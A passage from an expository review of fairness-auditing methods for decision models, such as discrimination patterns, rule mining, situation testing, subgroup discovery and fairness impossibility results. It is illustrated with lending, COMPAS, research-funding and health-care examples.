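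**Minimal patterns.** A discrimination pattern is minimal if all of its extensions are also discrimination patterns but none of the shorter patterns within it are. In the lending model, "woman, homeowner" is minimal when δ is 0.15. It scores 0.225, and its extensions score 0.172 and 0.167. The only shorter pattern, "woman", scores 0.109. The expert can read one entry instead of three and know that the problem remains whatever else the bank learns about the applicant.

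**Maximal patterns.** A pattern is maximal if it leaves at least one feature blank and none of its extensions are discrimination patterns. With δ at 0.2, the same entry, "woman, homeowner", is maximal because both extensions fall below the threshold. An expert might conclude that the bank can solve the problem by always asking how long the applicant has been a customer. With δ at 0.15, the summary would have led to the opposite conclusion, although the model is the same.

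A pattern is **Pareto optimal** if, compared with any other pattern, it has either a higher discrimination score or a higher probability. The table has four Pareto optimal patterns. "Woman, homeowner, new customer" is not one of them, because "woman, homeowner" has a higher score and covers more people.

Patterns selected by divergence score do not always lie on this Pareto front, although Choi and colleagues write that they do. The top ten on COMPAS all did, but in the lending model the third-ranked pattern, "woman, homeowner, new customer", does not.

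Selvam and colleagues tried the summaries on a circuit trained on COMPAS. Their data-repair experiment used a different circuit, so the totals differ from those in the previous section.

| Threshold δ | All patterns | Maximal | Minimal | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,445 | 170 | 103 | not reported |
| 0.05 | 2,338 | 74 | 10 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 1,164 | 0 | 1 | 28 |

At δ = 0.1, a report could therefore shrink from 1,164 entries to 28, or even to one. The one minimal pattern discloses that a person is not married when their recommended supervision level is low to medium. Selvam and colleagues count 512 extensions of it, but their own definition seems to give 1,124 if the other five features have two values each, as the total of 15,000 possible patterns implies. On that count, the minimal pattern represents all but 39 of the other patterns.

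They describe minimal patterns as identifying "the root of discrimination", which goes too far. A minimal pattern's extensions include cases where a person discloses their race or sex as well as their marital status, and the pattern doesn't show how much each attribute contributes. Since the discrimination score ignores the direction of a change, some extensions could favour the same people that other extensions harm.

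None of the 74 maximal patterns at δ = 0.05 included a supervision level. Selvam and colleagues take this to suggest that many people would not receive an unfair prediction if the model were also given their supervision level. An expert could check whether officials can record that level for everyone before they use the model.

### Sampling when a full search takes too long

Exact search on circuits doesn't save enough work to be practical with many features, so Selvam and colleagues also offer a sampling method. It starts from a blank form and adds one fact at a time until the form is complete. At each step it computes the scores of all the possible additions, records any that exceed δ, and picks one at random, with higher-scoring additions more likely. It repeats this from a new blank form until time runs out. A more elaborate version keeps track of which additions led to high scores on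 earlier runs. It explores widely at the start of each run and relies more on those results towards the end.

In three seconds on COMPAS, sampling found 751 patterns at δ = 0.05, while an exact search stopped after the same time found 347. In five seconds on the Income data, sampling found 1,090 and the exact search found 209. Sampling also found higher top scores on Income and Adult, but on COMPAS the exact search's top score was very slightly higher (0.2236 versus 0.2230).

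The quality of the summary matters more to the expert than the number of patterns. The three-second sample from COMPAS produced a Pareto front of 30 patterns, 27 of which were among the 38 on the true front. The expert would miss 11 patterns and see three that don't belong in the report, which seems good enough for a first look at a model.

Sampling cannot certify that a model is δ-fair, however long it runs, because it has no information about the combinations it didn't visit. An exact search has a proved bound for everything it skips. Sampling is also likely to have most trouble with patterns that appear only when attributes are combined. For example, with Kearns and colleagues' classifier, which approves only black men and white women, the scores would not direct the sampling towards black women until it had picked race or sex.

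### What a short report leaves out

The expert can only decide about patterns in the report. Somebody, often the developer who runs the tool, has already chosen the threshold, the ranking and the number of entries. As a result, a pattern can be left out of the report before anyone with knowledge of lending has considered it.

In the lending model at δ = 0.15, the pattern "woman, long-standing customer" has the second-highest score and covers the most people. The score falls to 0.100 if she does not own a home, so the pattern isn't minimal, and stays at 0.172 if she does, so it isn't maximal. A report that printed every minimal and maximal pattern would therefore omit it. Maximal patterns also exclude complete forms by definition, so they leave out people who have answered every question and still face a large change.

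Small groups are the most likely to be left out of the report. A Pareto front includes a group only if its score is higher than that of every larger group. Suppose disclosing ethnicity lowers the approval rate by 30 points for 1 per cent of applicants, and another pattern lowers it by 31 points for a different 5 per cent. The front will omit the smaller group, even though the groups share no members and fixing one pattern might not help the other group. The divergence score has a similar effect because fewer decisions need to change when a group is small.

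Selvam and colleagues write that unfairness to a minority is as undesirable as unfairness to a majority, but that extremely specific and improbable patterns are less useful in an audit. Discounting a rare pattern is reasonable when it is rare because it lists six facts about a person. It is much less reasonable when few people belong to the ethnic group the pattern names, and probability alone does not distinguish the two cases.

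One remedy is to give each group its own list. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that searches for rules linking groups of people to a classifier's predictions and keeps only those that cover enough cases. It searches separately for each sensitive group and each combination of groups, so that most of the rules are not about the largest groups. A pattern report could likewise rank the entries for each ethnic group separately. The report would be longer, but no group would be left out because another was bigger.

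Separate lists do not make the estimates for small groups more reliable. If a bank refuses half of all applicants, the chance that it refuses all four members of a group is about 6 per cent even if it treats them like everyone else. So at the usual 5 per cent standard of evidence, no result for a group of four could show a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) generalises this calculation to find the lowest refusal rate that would count as evidence for a group of any given size.

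Large numbers of candidates cause the opposite problem. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that testing many subgroups at once can flag some by chance. Testing each of the 15,000 possible COMPAS patterns separately at the 5 per cent significance level could be expected to produce about 750 false alarms, even if the model were perfectly fair. The pattern searches do not test for chance. They calculate scores exactly, but from a model whose probabilities are estimates.

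*KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for models that predict clinical risk, offers a sensible way to report this uncertainty. It flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and it estimates how large a difference the data could have revealed. It does not treat a weak estimate as evidence of no disparity. A pattern report could likewise list the groups with too few records to judge. If the report left these groups out, a credit officer would not know to ask for more files or look at the individual cases.

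Several recent tools shorten the report much further. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) compares two sets of data, such as a bank's records and the population it serves, and finds the subgroup whose share differs most between them. The toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) returns that subgroup as a readable description, and *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) continues the approach with descriptions such as white women older than 60. An expert can easily understand a single finding. But the share of a group that makes up 1 per cent of both datasets cannot differ by more than one percentage point, so this measure will rarely select a small group when a large group's share differs even modestly.

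*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) organises its report by feature instead. One measure shows whether the model treats protected groups differently overall, and others show how the difference varies with features such as income or age and where it is greatest. For a bank, such a report might show that the gap between men and women is widest at low incomes. The expert would then know which applications to examine, though the measures do not show that income causes the gap. The average for an income range could still hide how the model treats a small group within it.

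## Other tools that report discrimination: rules, matched comparisons and subgroups

A pattern report requires a probabilistic model of the decisions. Other tools work directly on a bank's old files or compare a model's predictions with what happened later. Their reports count different things, so the same bank can look fair in one and unfair in another.

### Rules from past decisions

The Pisa researchers who searched past decisions for discrimination around 2010 gave their readers if-then rules. Pedreschi and colleagues introduced the idea in 2008, and Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, worked it out in full. A rule has the form

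A, B → C.

C is a decision, such as a bad credit rating. A is membership of a protected group, and B, the context, is whatever else the rule specifies about a person. The rule's confidence is the share of people fitting A and B who received decision C. Its extended lift compares that share with the share among everyone in the context:

extended lift = confidence(A, B → C) / confidence(B → C).

These are the same two probabilities as in the discrimination score, but one is divided by the other instead of subtracted from it, and both are estimated by counting records instead of calculated from a model. The analyst lists the protected groups, which may be combinations such as older women, and sets a threshold α at which a rule counts as discriminatory.

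One rule from the German credit data (1,000 records) concerns non-single women whose savings are unknown. Of these women, 27 per cent had a bad credit rating, compared with 17.8 per cent of everyone whose savings are unknown. The extended lift is 0.27/0.178 = 1.52, so the women received bad ratings 52 per cent more often than that whole group. The rule doesn't count as discriminatory if the threshold α is 3, as in Ruggieri and colleagues' example.

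A ratio depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Among people with no checking account who wanted to buy a used car, 96.3 per cent had a good rating, compared with 84.6 per cent of the non-single women among them. The extended lift for good ratings is 0.88, which looks mild. For bad ratings, the figures are 3.7 and 15.4 per cent, and the lift is 4.15. The difference is 11.7 percentage points in both cases. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore define a stricter test that uses the larger of the two ratios.

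A high lift can come from just a few people. One context consisted of 18 people who had large savings and had been in their jobs for one to four years. The only two with bad ratings were also the only two aged over 52, which gives a lift of 9. If the two bad ratings had been assigned at random, they would have gone to that pair once in 153 times. That would be fairly strong evidence from a single test, but the German data yield 20 million rules about protected groups even when each rule must cover at least three people, so the search is bound to turn up many coincidences.

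Nobody can read 20 million rules, so an analyst using DCUBE searches them with queries in SQL, the standard database language, and has to know what to look for. Some of the results will show a disadvantaged group being favoured. For example, five women who had recently started work, with no known property and nobody to support their application, all had good ratings, a rate 2.14 times the average for people in their position. Ruggieri and colleagues suggest that a rule like this might reflect a policy of helping disadvantaged groups, and a credit officer would know whether the bank had such a policy.

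### When the records omit the protected group

Rules can also expose indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Suppose a bank's New York files contain nothing about race. A quarter of applicants in the city have a bad rating, but in one neighbourhood 95 per cent do. According to census data, 80 per cent of its residents are black.

Of every 100 applicants from that neighbourhood, five have good ratings and 80 are black. Even if all five good ratings went to black applicants, 75 of the 80 black applicants would have bad ones. That is 93.75 per cent, or 3.75 times the rate for the city. The calculation assumes that applicants have the same racial mix as residents, which someone who knows the branch would have to confirm.

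Comparing these applicants with the whole city reveals the proxy. A discrimination score that took the neighbourhood as given would be close to zero, as with the maternity-pay field.

If the protected group also lives in other places, the analyst needs to know how much of the group the proxy covers. Ruggieri and colleagues tested this by hiding the protected attributes in the German data. Among people with critical credit histories and low savings, 16.7 per cent of those aged 30 or under had bad ratings, compared with 2.7 per cent overall. They supposed that an analyst knew two facts about this context: at least 95 per cent of the young people were non-single women, and at least 70 per cent of the non-single women were young. It follows that the lift for non-single women was at least 3.19, and the true figure was 3.37. If the analyst could be sure of only 90 per cent instead of 95, the guaranteed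 lift would fall to 1.93. Background knowledge therefore has to be precise about a small group to be of much use here.

### Comparing each person with similar people

Romei and colleagues object that a rule's two percentages mix people with different qualifications. If the women in a context have less experience than the men, a high lift may reflect that difference in experience, and the report includes many differences that have a lawful explanation. Their alternative copies situation testing, a legal method in which pairs of testers, such as a man and a woman with equivalent CVs, apply for the same job. The software version, which Luong, Ruggieri and Turini published in 2011, looks for matching applicants in existing records.

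Suppose the bank refused a small loan to a woman who works part-time. With k = 4, the software finds the four women and the four men most similar to her in the features that may lawfully affect the decision. The bank refused three of those women and one of those men, so the risk difference is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. If this reaches a threshold t, the software labels her as a victim of discrimination. The software repeats this for every woman the bank refused, then trains a second classifier to predict the labels from the other features. The report consists of short rules from that classifier, such as "part-time work and a loan under €5,000".

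Romei and colleagues applied the method to 3,790 applications to a 2008 call for Italian research funding. The call had a junior programme for researchers without permanent posts and a senior programme for those with them. Peer reviewers rejected any proposal that fell short of full marks. In the junior programme, 31 of 923 proposals led by women passed (3.4 per cent), compared with 43 of 881 led by men (4.9 per cent). In the senior programme, 31 of 792 proposals led by women passed (3.9 per cent), compared with 100 of 1,194 led by men (8.4 per cent). Romei and colleagues left out the interviews that followed, partly because the panel had responded to unrecorded factors, such as how well the applicants spoke.

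They compared each rejected proposal led by a woman with its eight nearest neighbours from each sex, using the leader's age and publications, the budget, the research area and similar features. The threshold for a label was a risk difference of 0.10. With eight neighbours of each sex, the risk difference moves in steps of 0.125, so one extra rejection among the women was enough. The software labelled 26 per cent of the women's rejected proposals in the junior programme and 38 per cent in the senior one. By my calculation, if men and women had passed at the same rate and the neighbours had been random samples, chance alone would have led to labels on about 21 and 28 per cent. A label on one proposal is therefore weak evidence of discrimination against its leader.

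The most accurate classifier of these labels had more than 2,000 branches, too many for a legal expert to check. The analysts instead picked four rules from the ten best classifiers, partly because the rules were readable or matched known stereotypes. They then ran a regression within each context to test whether sex still made a difference after controlling for features such as age, cost and publications.

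| Programme and context | Men who passed | Women who passed | Regression result for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior: life sciences, two or more young researchers costing at least €244,000, leader with at most 12 publications and many co-authors | 2 of 8 | 0 of 25 | Significant at 90% |
| Senior: physical and analytical chemistry, total cost at least €1,358,000, leader aged 35 or under | 2 of 9 | 0 of 11 | Significant at 95% |
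| Junior: at least €187,000 for young researchers and €70,000 for established ones | 4 of 16 | 0 of 14 | Not significant |
| Senior: leader aged 32 or under, request of at least €310,000 | 16 of 131 | 1 of 70 | Significant at 99% |

Romei and colleagues concluded that the rules had revealed contexts of prima facie discrimination, meaning evidence that would support a legal claim unless rebutted. They suggest that reviewers in the life sciences could not tell how much the leader had contributed to papers with many authors, and fell back on a stereotype about women. They were more cautious about the third context, where reviewers may have had a legitimate reason to mark women down, because the call was meant to support young researchers and the women planned to spend proportionately more on established ones. However, the call set no limit on such spending, and Romei and colleagues left the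 question to legal argument.

The fourth context is the most convincing. If its 17 successes had been distributed at random, women would have had at most one about 0.5 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure is 5 per cent for the life sciences and 19 per cent for chemistry. Even the fourth result needs confirmation, because the analysts found the contexts and ran the regressions on the same applications. They also lacked good measures of scientific productivity and professional networks, which might explain some of the gap.

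*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) extends the method, but it requires access to the decision model and a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others.

An auditor with access to a model can also change one person's details and score that person again, instead of searching for similar people. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, does this for software that ranks job applicants. The auditor divides the features into merit and protected proxies, sets the proxies to the values of the advantaged group, and lists the decisions that change. On Adult, an income-prediction dataset, reviewing 5 per cent of decisions in the order produced by this method uncovered 55 per cent of the harmed candidates, compared with 6 per cent when reviewing by group membership.

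The comparison favours the method because Barach defines a harmed candidate as one whose rejection becomes an acceptance under the same re-scoring. The test also misses any proxy that the auditor classifies as merit. The Italian study has the same weakness, because matching people on a proxy can hide discrimination that works through that proxy.

### Where a model makes more mistakes

The reports described so far compare decisions without checking whether they were correct. Subgroup finders can look for groups in which a model's predictions are worse. According to *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a useful result must show a substantial gap in performance, and the members of the subgroup must share characteristics that people can interpret.

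*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method that psychologists use to check whether test questions are unfairly hard for some groups. It needs a model's predictions, the true outcomes and a set of features to examine. To examine age, for example, the algorithm sorts people from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of how far each person's error lies above or below the average error. If the model overestimates outcomes for people under 25, the total climbs until that age and then falls back to zero. The peak shows where to split the data. If the split passes a significance test, the algorithm repeats the search within each part, which produces a tree of subgroups.

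FairTree also separates bias, where predictions for a group are systematically too high or too low, from variance, where they are less reliable. In one of Debelak's examples, a model that marks essays might consistently score non-native speakers too low (bias), or it might grade some of them accurately and others arbitrarily (variance). Developers may need to change how they train the model to correct bias, while variance often means that they need more or better data on the group. The algorithm tests for variance with a second running total, based on squared errors, after removing any difference in the averages.

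Debelak tested FairTree on simulated data with 500 people. When the model was biased against 100 of them, FairTree detected a disparity in 91 per cent of runs. With the same bias against only 50 people, the rate fell to 32 per cent, but it was 94 per cent when the bias was twice as large. An empty FairTree report is therefore only weak evidence that a model is not biased against a small minority. SliceLine, an earlier tool that searches for groups with high errors, found nothing at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it detected the disparity in at most 36 per cent of runs, even when the groups were equal in size.

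FairTree can also identify the wrong feature. In another simulation, the model penalised one essay topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree detected a disparity in every run but identified the right feature in only 66 per cent of them. A teacher who knew how pupils chose their topics would be better able to work out what had happened.

Debelak planted two faults in a model's predictions on the Adult dataset: a constant error for people under 25, and random noise for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree found both and ignored a meaningless control feature. But the version Debelak recommends classified each fault as a mixture of bias and variance, probably because even trivial differences are statistically significant in a large sample. A slower version classified them correctly.

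Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, build some protection against confusion between features into the search itself. Their tool, DiffSub, compares two populations and looks for a short description s that maximises

G(s) · E(s) − λ · C(s).

G is higher when the description covers many people in both populations, and E is higher when outcomes differ more between the people covered in each. C measures how well other features predict the outcome among the people covered. With λ near zero, the search can return subgroups where the difference between men and women arises through their jobs or incomes. A higher λ favours subgroups in which those features no longer predict the outcome, so the remaining difference is more likely to come from sex itself.

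DiffSub can also compare the errors of two models. On Adult, it found that a simple model misclassified 20 per cent of people who had medium to high capital gains and no doctorate, while a more flexible model misclassified 3 per cent of them. Xu and Vreeken treat such findings as hypotheses that need outside validation or domain expertise.

### An audit without true outcomes or group membership

Many auditors lack true outcomes, as a bank does for the people it refused, and some also lack data on group membership.

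Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, faced both problems. Between 2012 and 2023, a Dutch agency used a risk score to help decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming the grant for living away from home. The score used each student's type of education, age and distance to their parents' address. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

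The researchers wanted to know whether a tool could have pointed to the problem without data on students' origins. The tool divides people into clusters by repeatedly splitting the cluster in which a chosen measure varies most, then tests the differences on data it has set aside. The measure can be a model's error rate, but the agency had investigated only 3,179 students, so the researchers instead used the share of students the algorithm classed as high risk.

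The tool divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. In the worst-affected cluster, 50 per cent of students were high risk, compared with 3 and 19 per cent in the other two. Students in this cluster were more often in vocational education and tended to live near their parents. Holstege and colleagues used national statistics to estimate that 41 per cent of them had a non-European migration background, compared with 10 and 17 per cent in the other clusters.

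The gap in risk is unsurprising, since the tool formed its clusters from the same three features that produced the score. The important finding is the link with migration background, which came from the national statistics. An official who received only the clusters would have needed to know who tends to study at vocational colleges and live near their parents to notice this link. Holstege and colleagues likewise say that the tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination without human expertise.

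The tools also handle incomplete records differently. *humancompatible.detect* discards any row with a missing value, so it would never examine the women in the lending model's one pattern at δ = 0.2, who had left a question blank. The table compares the tools on this and other points.

| Tool | Needs true outcomes? | What it audits | Missing features | Who chooses the comparison variables | Output |
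|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination patterns | No | Model | Averages over possible values | Analyst names sensitive attributes; search combines the rest | Ranked or summarised list of situations |
| Classification rules in DCUBE | No | Past decisions | Can treat "unknown" as a value | Analyst lists protected groups; search combines the rest | Database of rules to query |
| Situation testing by Romei and colleagues | No | Past decisions | Assumes complete records | Analyst chooses features for matching | Labels on individuals, then short rules |
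| Barach's re-scoring | No | Model | Assumes complete records | Auditor separates merit from proxies | Ranked list of individual decisions |
| Debelak's FairTree | Yes | Model | Assumes complete records | Auditor chooses features to test | Tree of subgroups, marked as bias or variance |
| Xu and Vreeken's DiffSub | Only to compare errors | Data or models | Assumes complete records | Analyst chooses the two populations and the features | One subgroup, described by a short rule |
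| Clustering by Holstege and colleagues | Only to measure errors | Model or rule-based system | Audit left out students whose risk was unknown | Auditor chooses features and measure | Clusters with their typical characteristics |

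## The argument for leaving the decision to experts

The Dutch auditors needed outside knowledge to interpret their clusters. Choi and colleagues make a broader claim, that only domain experts solve fairness problems, but they give it one paragraph and leave most of the reasoning implicit. Written out, the argument might run:

1. A pattern report shows that a model's decisions vary with a sensitive attribute, not that the variation is wrong.
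2. Whether it is wrong depends on how the data arose, what the recorded outcome means and which fairness criterion matters.
3. The data alone do not settle these questions.
4. Domain experts know what is missing.
5. A report lets them apply that knowledge.

Therefore, fairness tools should assist experts, not replace them.

The safest premise is the first, that the same discrimination score can come from a prejudiced loan officer or from a real difference in repayment. The main exception is when a rule forbids any use of the attribute. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, a review for the European Commission, defines direct discrimination as treating a person differently because they belong to a protected group. If two complete application forms differ only in sex and the model gives the applicants different chances, the report has more or less identified a case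 of direct discrimination, and nobody needs to ask how the branches kept their records.

### Fairness criteria can conflict

Someone has to choose a fairness criterion because a model often cannot meet all of them. In the bank example, 60 of the 100 male applicants and 40 of the 100 female applicants would repay. The bank's first classifier satisfied equalized odds.

Now suppose the bank wants calibration, which means a score has the same meaning for everyone. If the model gives some applicants an 80 per cent chance of repaying, then 80 per cent of the men and 80 per cent of the women in that group should repay. A second classifier gives each applicant a score of either 80 or 30 per cent and approves those with 80. It is perfectly calibrated if 60 men and 20 women get the higher score.

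| | Equalized odds: men | Equalized odds: women | Calibrated: men | Calibrated: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of 100 | 56 | 44 | 60 | 20 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 86% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 27% | 14% | 30% | 30% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Approval rate among those who would not | 20% | 20% | 30% | 7% |

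Under the calibrated classifier, a woman who would repay is half as likely to be approved as a man who would repay. Under the other classifier, they are equally likely to be approved, but an approved woman is less likely to repay than an approved man, so the bank has a reason to treat approved women and men differently.

A better scoring method would not remove the conflict. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that calibrated scores can have the same average in both groups, both among people who would repay and among people who would not, only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of people who would repay.

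The reasoning is short in the bank's case. Calibrated scores must average out to the base rate. Let a be the average score of people who would repay and b the average score of people who would not, and suppose that both are the same for men and women. Then

men: 0.6a + 0.4b = 0.6, so b = 1.5(1 − a)

women: 0.4a + 0.6b = 0.4, so b = 0.67(1 − a).

Both equations can hold only if a is 1 and b is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies no matter who or what produces the scores, so a loan officer who rates applicants by hand faces the same choice.

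This conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, the commercial risk score that the dataset is named after. As Tolan recounts, journalists at ProPublica found that 42 per cent of black defendants who had not reoffended within two years had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 22 per cent of white defendants who had not reoffended. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

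Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both could be right. For any yes-or-no classification,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, and PPV is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders who are labelled high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who are not. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so p / (1 − p) is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, black defendants who do not reoffend must be 1.6 times as likely to be labelled high-risk as white defendants who do not reoffend.

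The equation does not determine which figures should be equal, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The answer may depend on what happens to people labelled high-risk. Chouldechova analyses a policy under which they serve longer sentences. If the label adds a year, ProPublica's figures imply that black defendants who would not reoffend serve 2.4 months longer on average than white defendants who would not. But some federal courts use a risk score to decide who gets support, and a mistaken high-risk label is then closer to a benefit. An official who runs the programme knows how the court uses the score.

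How the records arose also matters, because the conflict exists only if the base rates differ. The bank counted 60 women as bad risks. If 20 of them had merely missed the thirty-day deadline at one branch and would have counted as good risks at the other, men and women would have the same base rate, and the theorem would no longer apply. Error rates can also make a score look fairer when the police are behaving worse. Tolan describes how police could lower the false positive rate by arresting more innocent people, whom the model then classifies as low risk.

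A pattern report contains little of this information. In the example, disclosing that an applicant is a woman lowers her chance of approval by 20 percentage points under the calibrated classifier and by 6 points under the other. With δ at 0.1, the report would list only the calibrated classifier's gap. Because the report does not include repayment figures, the credit officer could not learn from it that closing this gap would make approval mean different things for men and women.

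### The same data from two different worlds

Hardt and colleagues proved that it can be impossible for a bank to work out from its own files whether a model is unfair, even with plenty of data. The proof also applies to their own method.

They describe two imaginary worlds, each with two groups of equal size. In both worlds, 88 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second would repay a loan.

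In the first world, the bank has a measure of each applicant's financial activity, which depends only on whether the applicant is someone who repays. The bank also knows what language the applicant speaks at home, which reveals the applicant's group but has no other connection with repayment. The most accurate score gives the first group a bonus and the second a penalty, which looks like profiling.

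In the second world, the first group is wealthier, and the chance that someone repays depends only on wealth. Wealth is therefore the most accurate score, and many people would see no direct discrimination in using it.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two worlds produce identical data. A is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, and Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for those who do not. In the first world, financial activity is Y plus random noise, and the best score is financial activity plus A. Members of the first group who repay therefore have scores centred on 1 + 1 = 2, and those who do not repay have scores centred on 0. In the second world, wealth in the first group follows the same mixture, with 88 per cent of people around 2 and 12 per cent around 0. The second group's figures also match. In both worlds, a person with score r repays with probability 1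 / (1 + e^(−2r)), whichever group they belong to.

Any test or correction that uses only group, repayment and score must therefore give the same result in both worlds. To achieve equalized odds, the bank subtracts A from the score. In the first world, this removes the profiling and leaves financial activity. In the second world, a member of the first group then needs two more units of wealth than a member of the second to get the same score. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination".

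Seeing the separate features doesn't help much either. If the bank had columns for group, financial activity and wealth, and wealth was always the sum of the other two, the data would fit both accounts. A pattern report uses only the joint distribution of the features and the decision, so it would also be the same under both. For an applicant whose financial activity is zero, disclosing membership of the first group would raise the probability of repayment from 50 to 88 per cent, a discrimination score of 0.38. To interpret this pattern, a credit officer would have to know what the bank had measured and which features affect which.

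Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, make the same point with visas. If an applicant's country, religion and type of work all affect whether they get a visa, the resulting data could look identical to data from a system in which religion makes no difference. They recommend using experiments as well as expert knowledge. For example, researchers could send health-care professionals two patient profiles that differ only in the patient's name and compare the recommended treatments. But few parts of a person's ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination.

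The third premise is therefore true of the records a bank already has, but new data can settle some questions. The bank could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see who repays. It could also apply one definition of default to the payment histories from both branches.

Existing data can also settle some modelling questions. Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck describe a classifier whose average prediction is 65 per cent for one group and 52 per cent for the other. A model that wrongly assumes a certain feature is equally common in both groups would put both averages at 55 per cent, making the classifier appear fair. The bank can avoid this mistake without special knowledge of lending by counting how often the feature occurs in each group.

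### A label that measured the wrong thing

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a real case in which the meaning of the label was crucial. American health systems used a commercial risk score to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The aim was to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

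The researchers compared 6,079 black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Cost understated black patients' needs because they had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. If the hospital had selected patients so that black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy, the black share of those automatically selected would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

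A simple comparison of the groups' scores or costs would not have revealed this. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and white patients' at the 50th, so if anything the algorithm seemed to favour black patients. Their care also cost more on average, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But they had 1.9 active conditions each, compared with 1.2 for white patients. Based on the hospital's figures, that is roughly $4,400 of spending per condition for black patients and $6,300 for white patients.

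Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by linking the scores to diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. To do this, they needed more data and a suspicion that cost was a poor substitute for illness. According to NIHCM's summary of the study, *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, changing the model to also predict the number of chronic conditions reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

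The case supports the claim that data alone don't settle what a label means, but it casts doubt on the claim that domain experts know what is missing. Health systems relied on this score even though they employ many people who understand medicine. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. Some doctors may well have known that their black patients were getting less care than they needed but not that the software used cost as its label, while the people who chose that label may not have known about the gap in care.

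People who aren't domain experts also know some of the missing facts. Kusner and Loftus argue that developers should work with the people an algorithm is likely to affect, who can best supply historical context and help with difficult ethical questions. A woman who has been through the bank's application process may know that staff at one branch discourage part-time workers from applying, even if the credit officer does not.

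Facts about the data are also different from judgements about fairness. In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, A. Feder Cooper (2020) criticises research that treats people's opinions about fairness as a standard for choosing between definitions. Such research assumes that people judge fairness well and broadly agree about it. Cooper cites the American dispute over affirmative action as evidence that they don't agree. Two credit officers could agree completely on how the bank recorded its defaults and still disagree about whether to close the gap between men and women.

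### Writing the knowledge into the model beforehand

If experts know how the data went wrong, they could tell the developers before training instead of waiting for a list of patterns. The model could then correct the problem, and nobody would have to review the entries one by one.

The hidden-label method of Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck learns to predict the hidden, fair outcome instead of the recorded one. It assumes demographic parity, and also that the recorded outcome depends only on the fair outcome and the person's sex, not on anything else in the file. The second assumption fails at the bank with two definitions of default. A woman who paid forty days late has a default on file at one branch and a clean record at the other, so the recorded outcome also depends on the branch.

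Without the assumption, the data place no useful limits on the hidden outcome. Even with it, the model could swap "good risk" and "bad risk" throughout, adjust its other probabilities, and fit the records equally well while making the opposite decisions. The researchers therefore start training with the fair outcomes set equal to the recorded ones.

They could check the recovered outcomes only on synthetic data, which they generated from a model that met their assumptions. On this data, their method was about 17 percentage points more accurate than a standard classifier with a fairness constraint. On real data, they could only measure how closely the predictions matched recorded outcomes, which might be biased.

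*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2026) lets people describe the bias in logical rules. Under one rule, applicants get a loan if they can repay it and no bias intervenes. Under another, bias intervenes for 10 per cent of applicants from a poor neighbourhood. During training, the classifier predicts who can repay, the program applies the rules to that prediction, and the developers compare the result with the bank's recorded decisions. For new applicants, the bank can drop the rules and use the classifier's prediction directly.

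The rules can describe several kinds of bias:

- A loan officer may reject creditworthy people from one group, which makes the label wrong.
- A feature may be a poor measure for one group. "Days worked in the past three years" understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave.
- Past discrimination may have lowered a group's income, so that its members really do default more often. Someone then has to decide whether the bank should lend as if that discrimination had never happened.

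All three could produce the same gap in a pattern report, but they call for different corrections.

Adriaensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with a known amount of bias. When the rules contained the correct probabilities, the method came close to a classifier trained on unbiased data. It also preserved real differences between groups, which methods that enforce parity wrongly removed. When the true bias probability was 0.3, results got worse as the assumed probability moved away from 0.3, although small errors did little harm.

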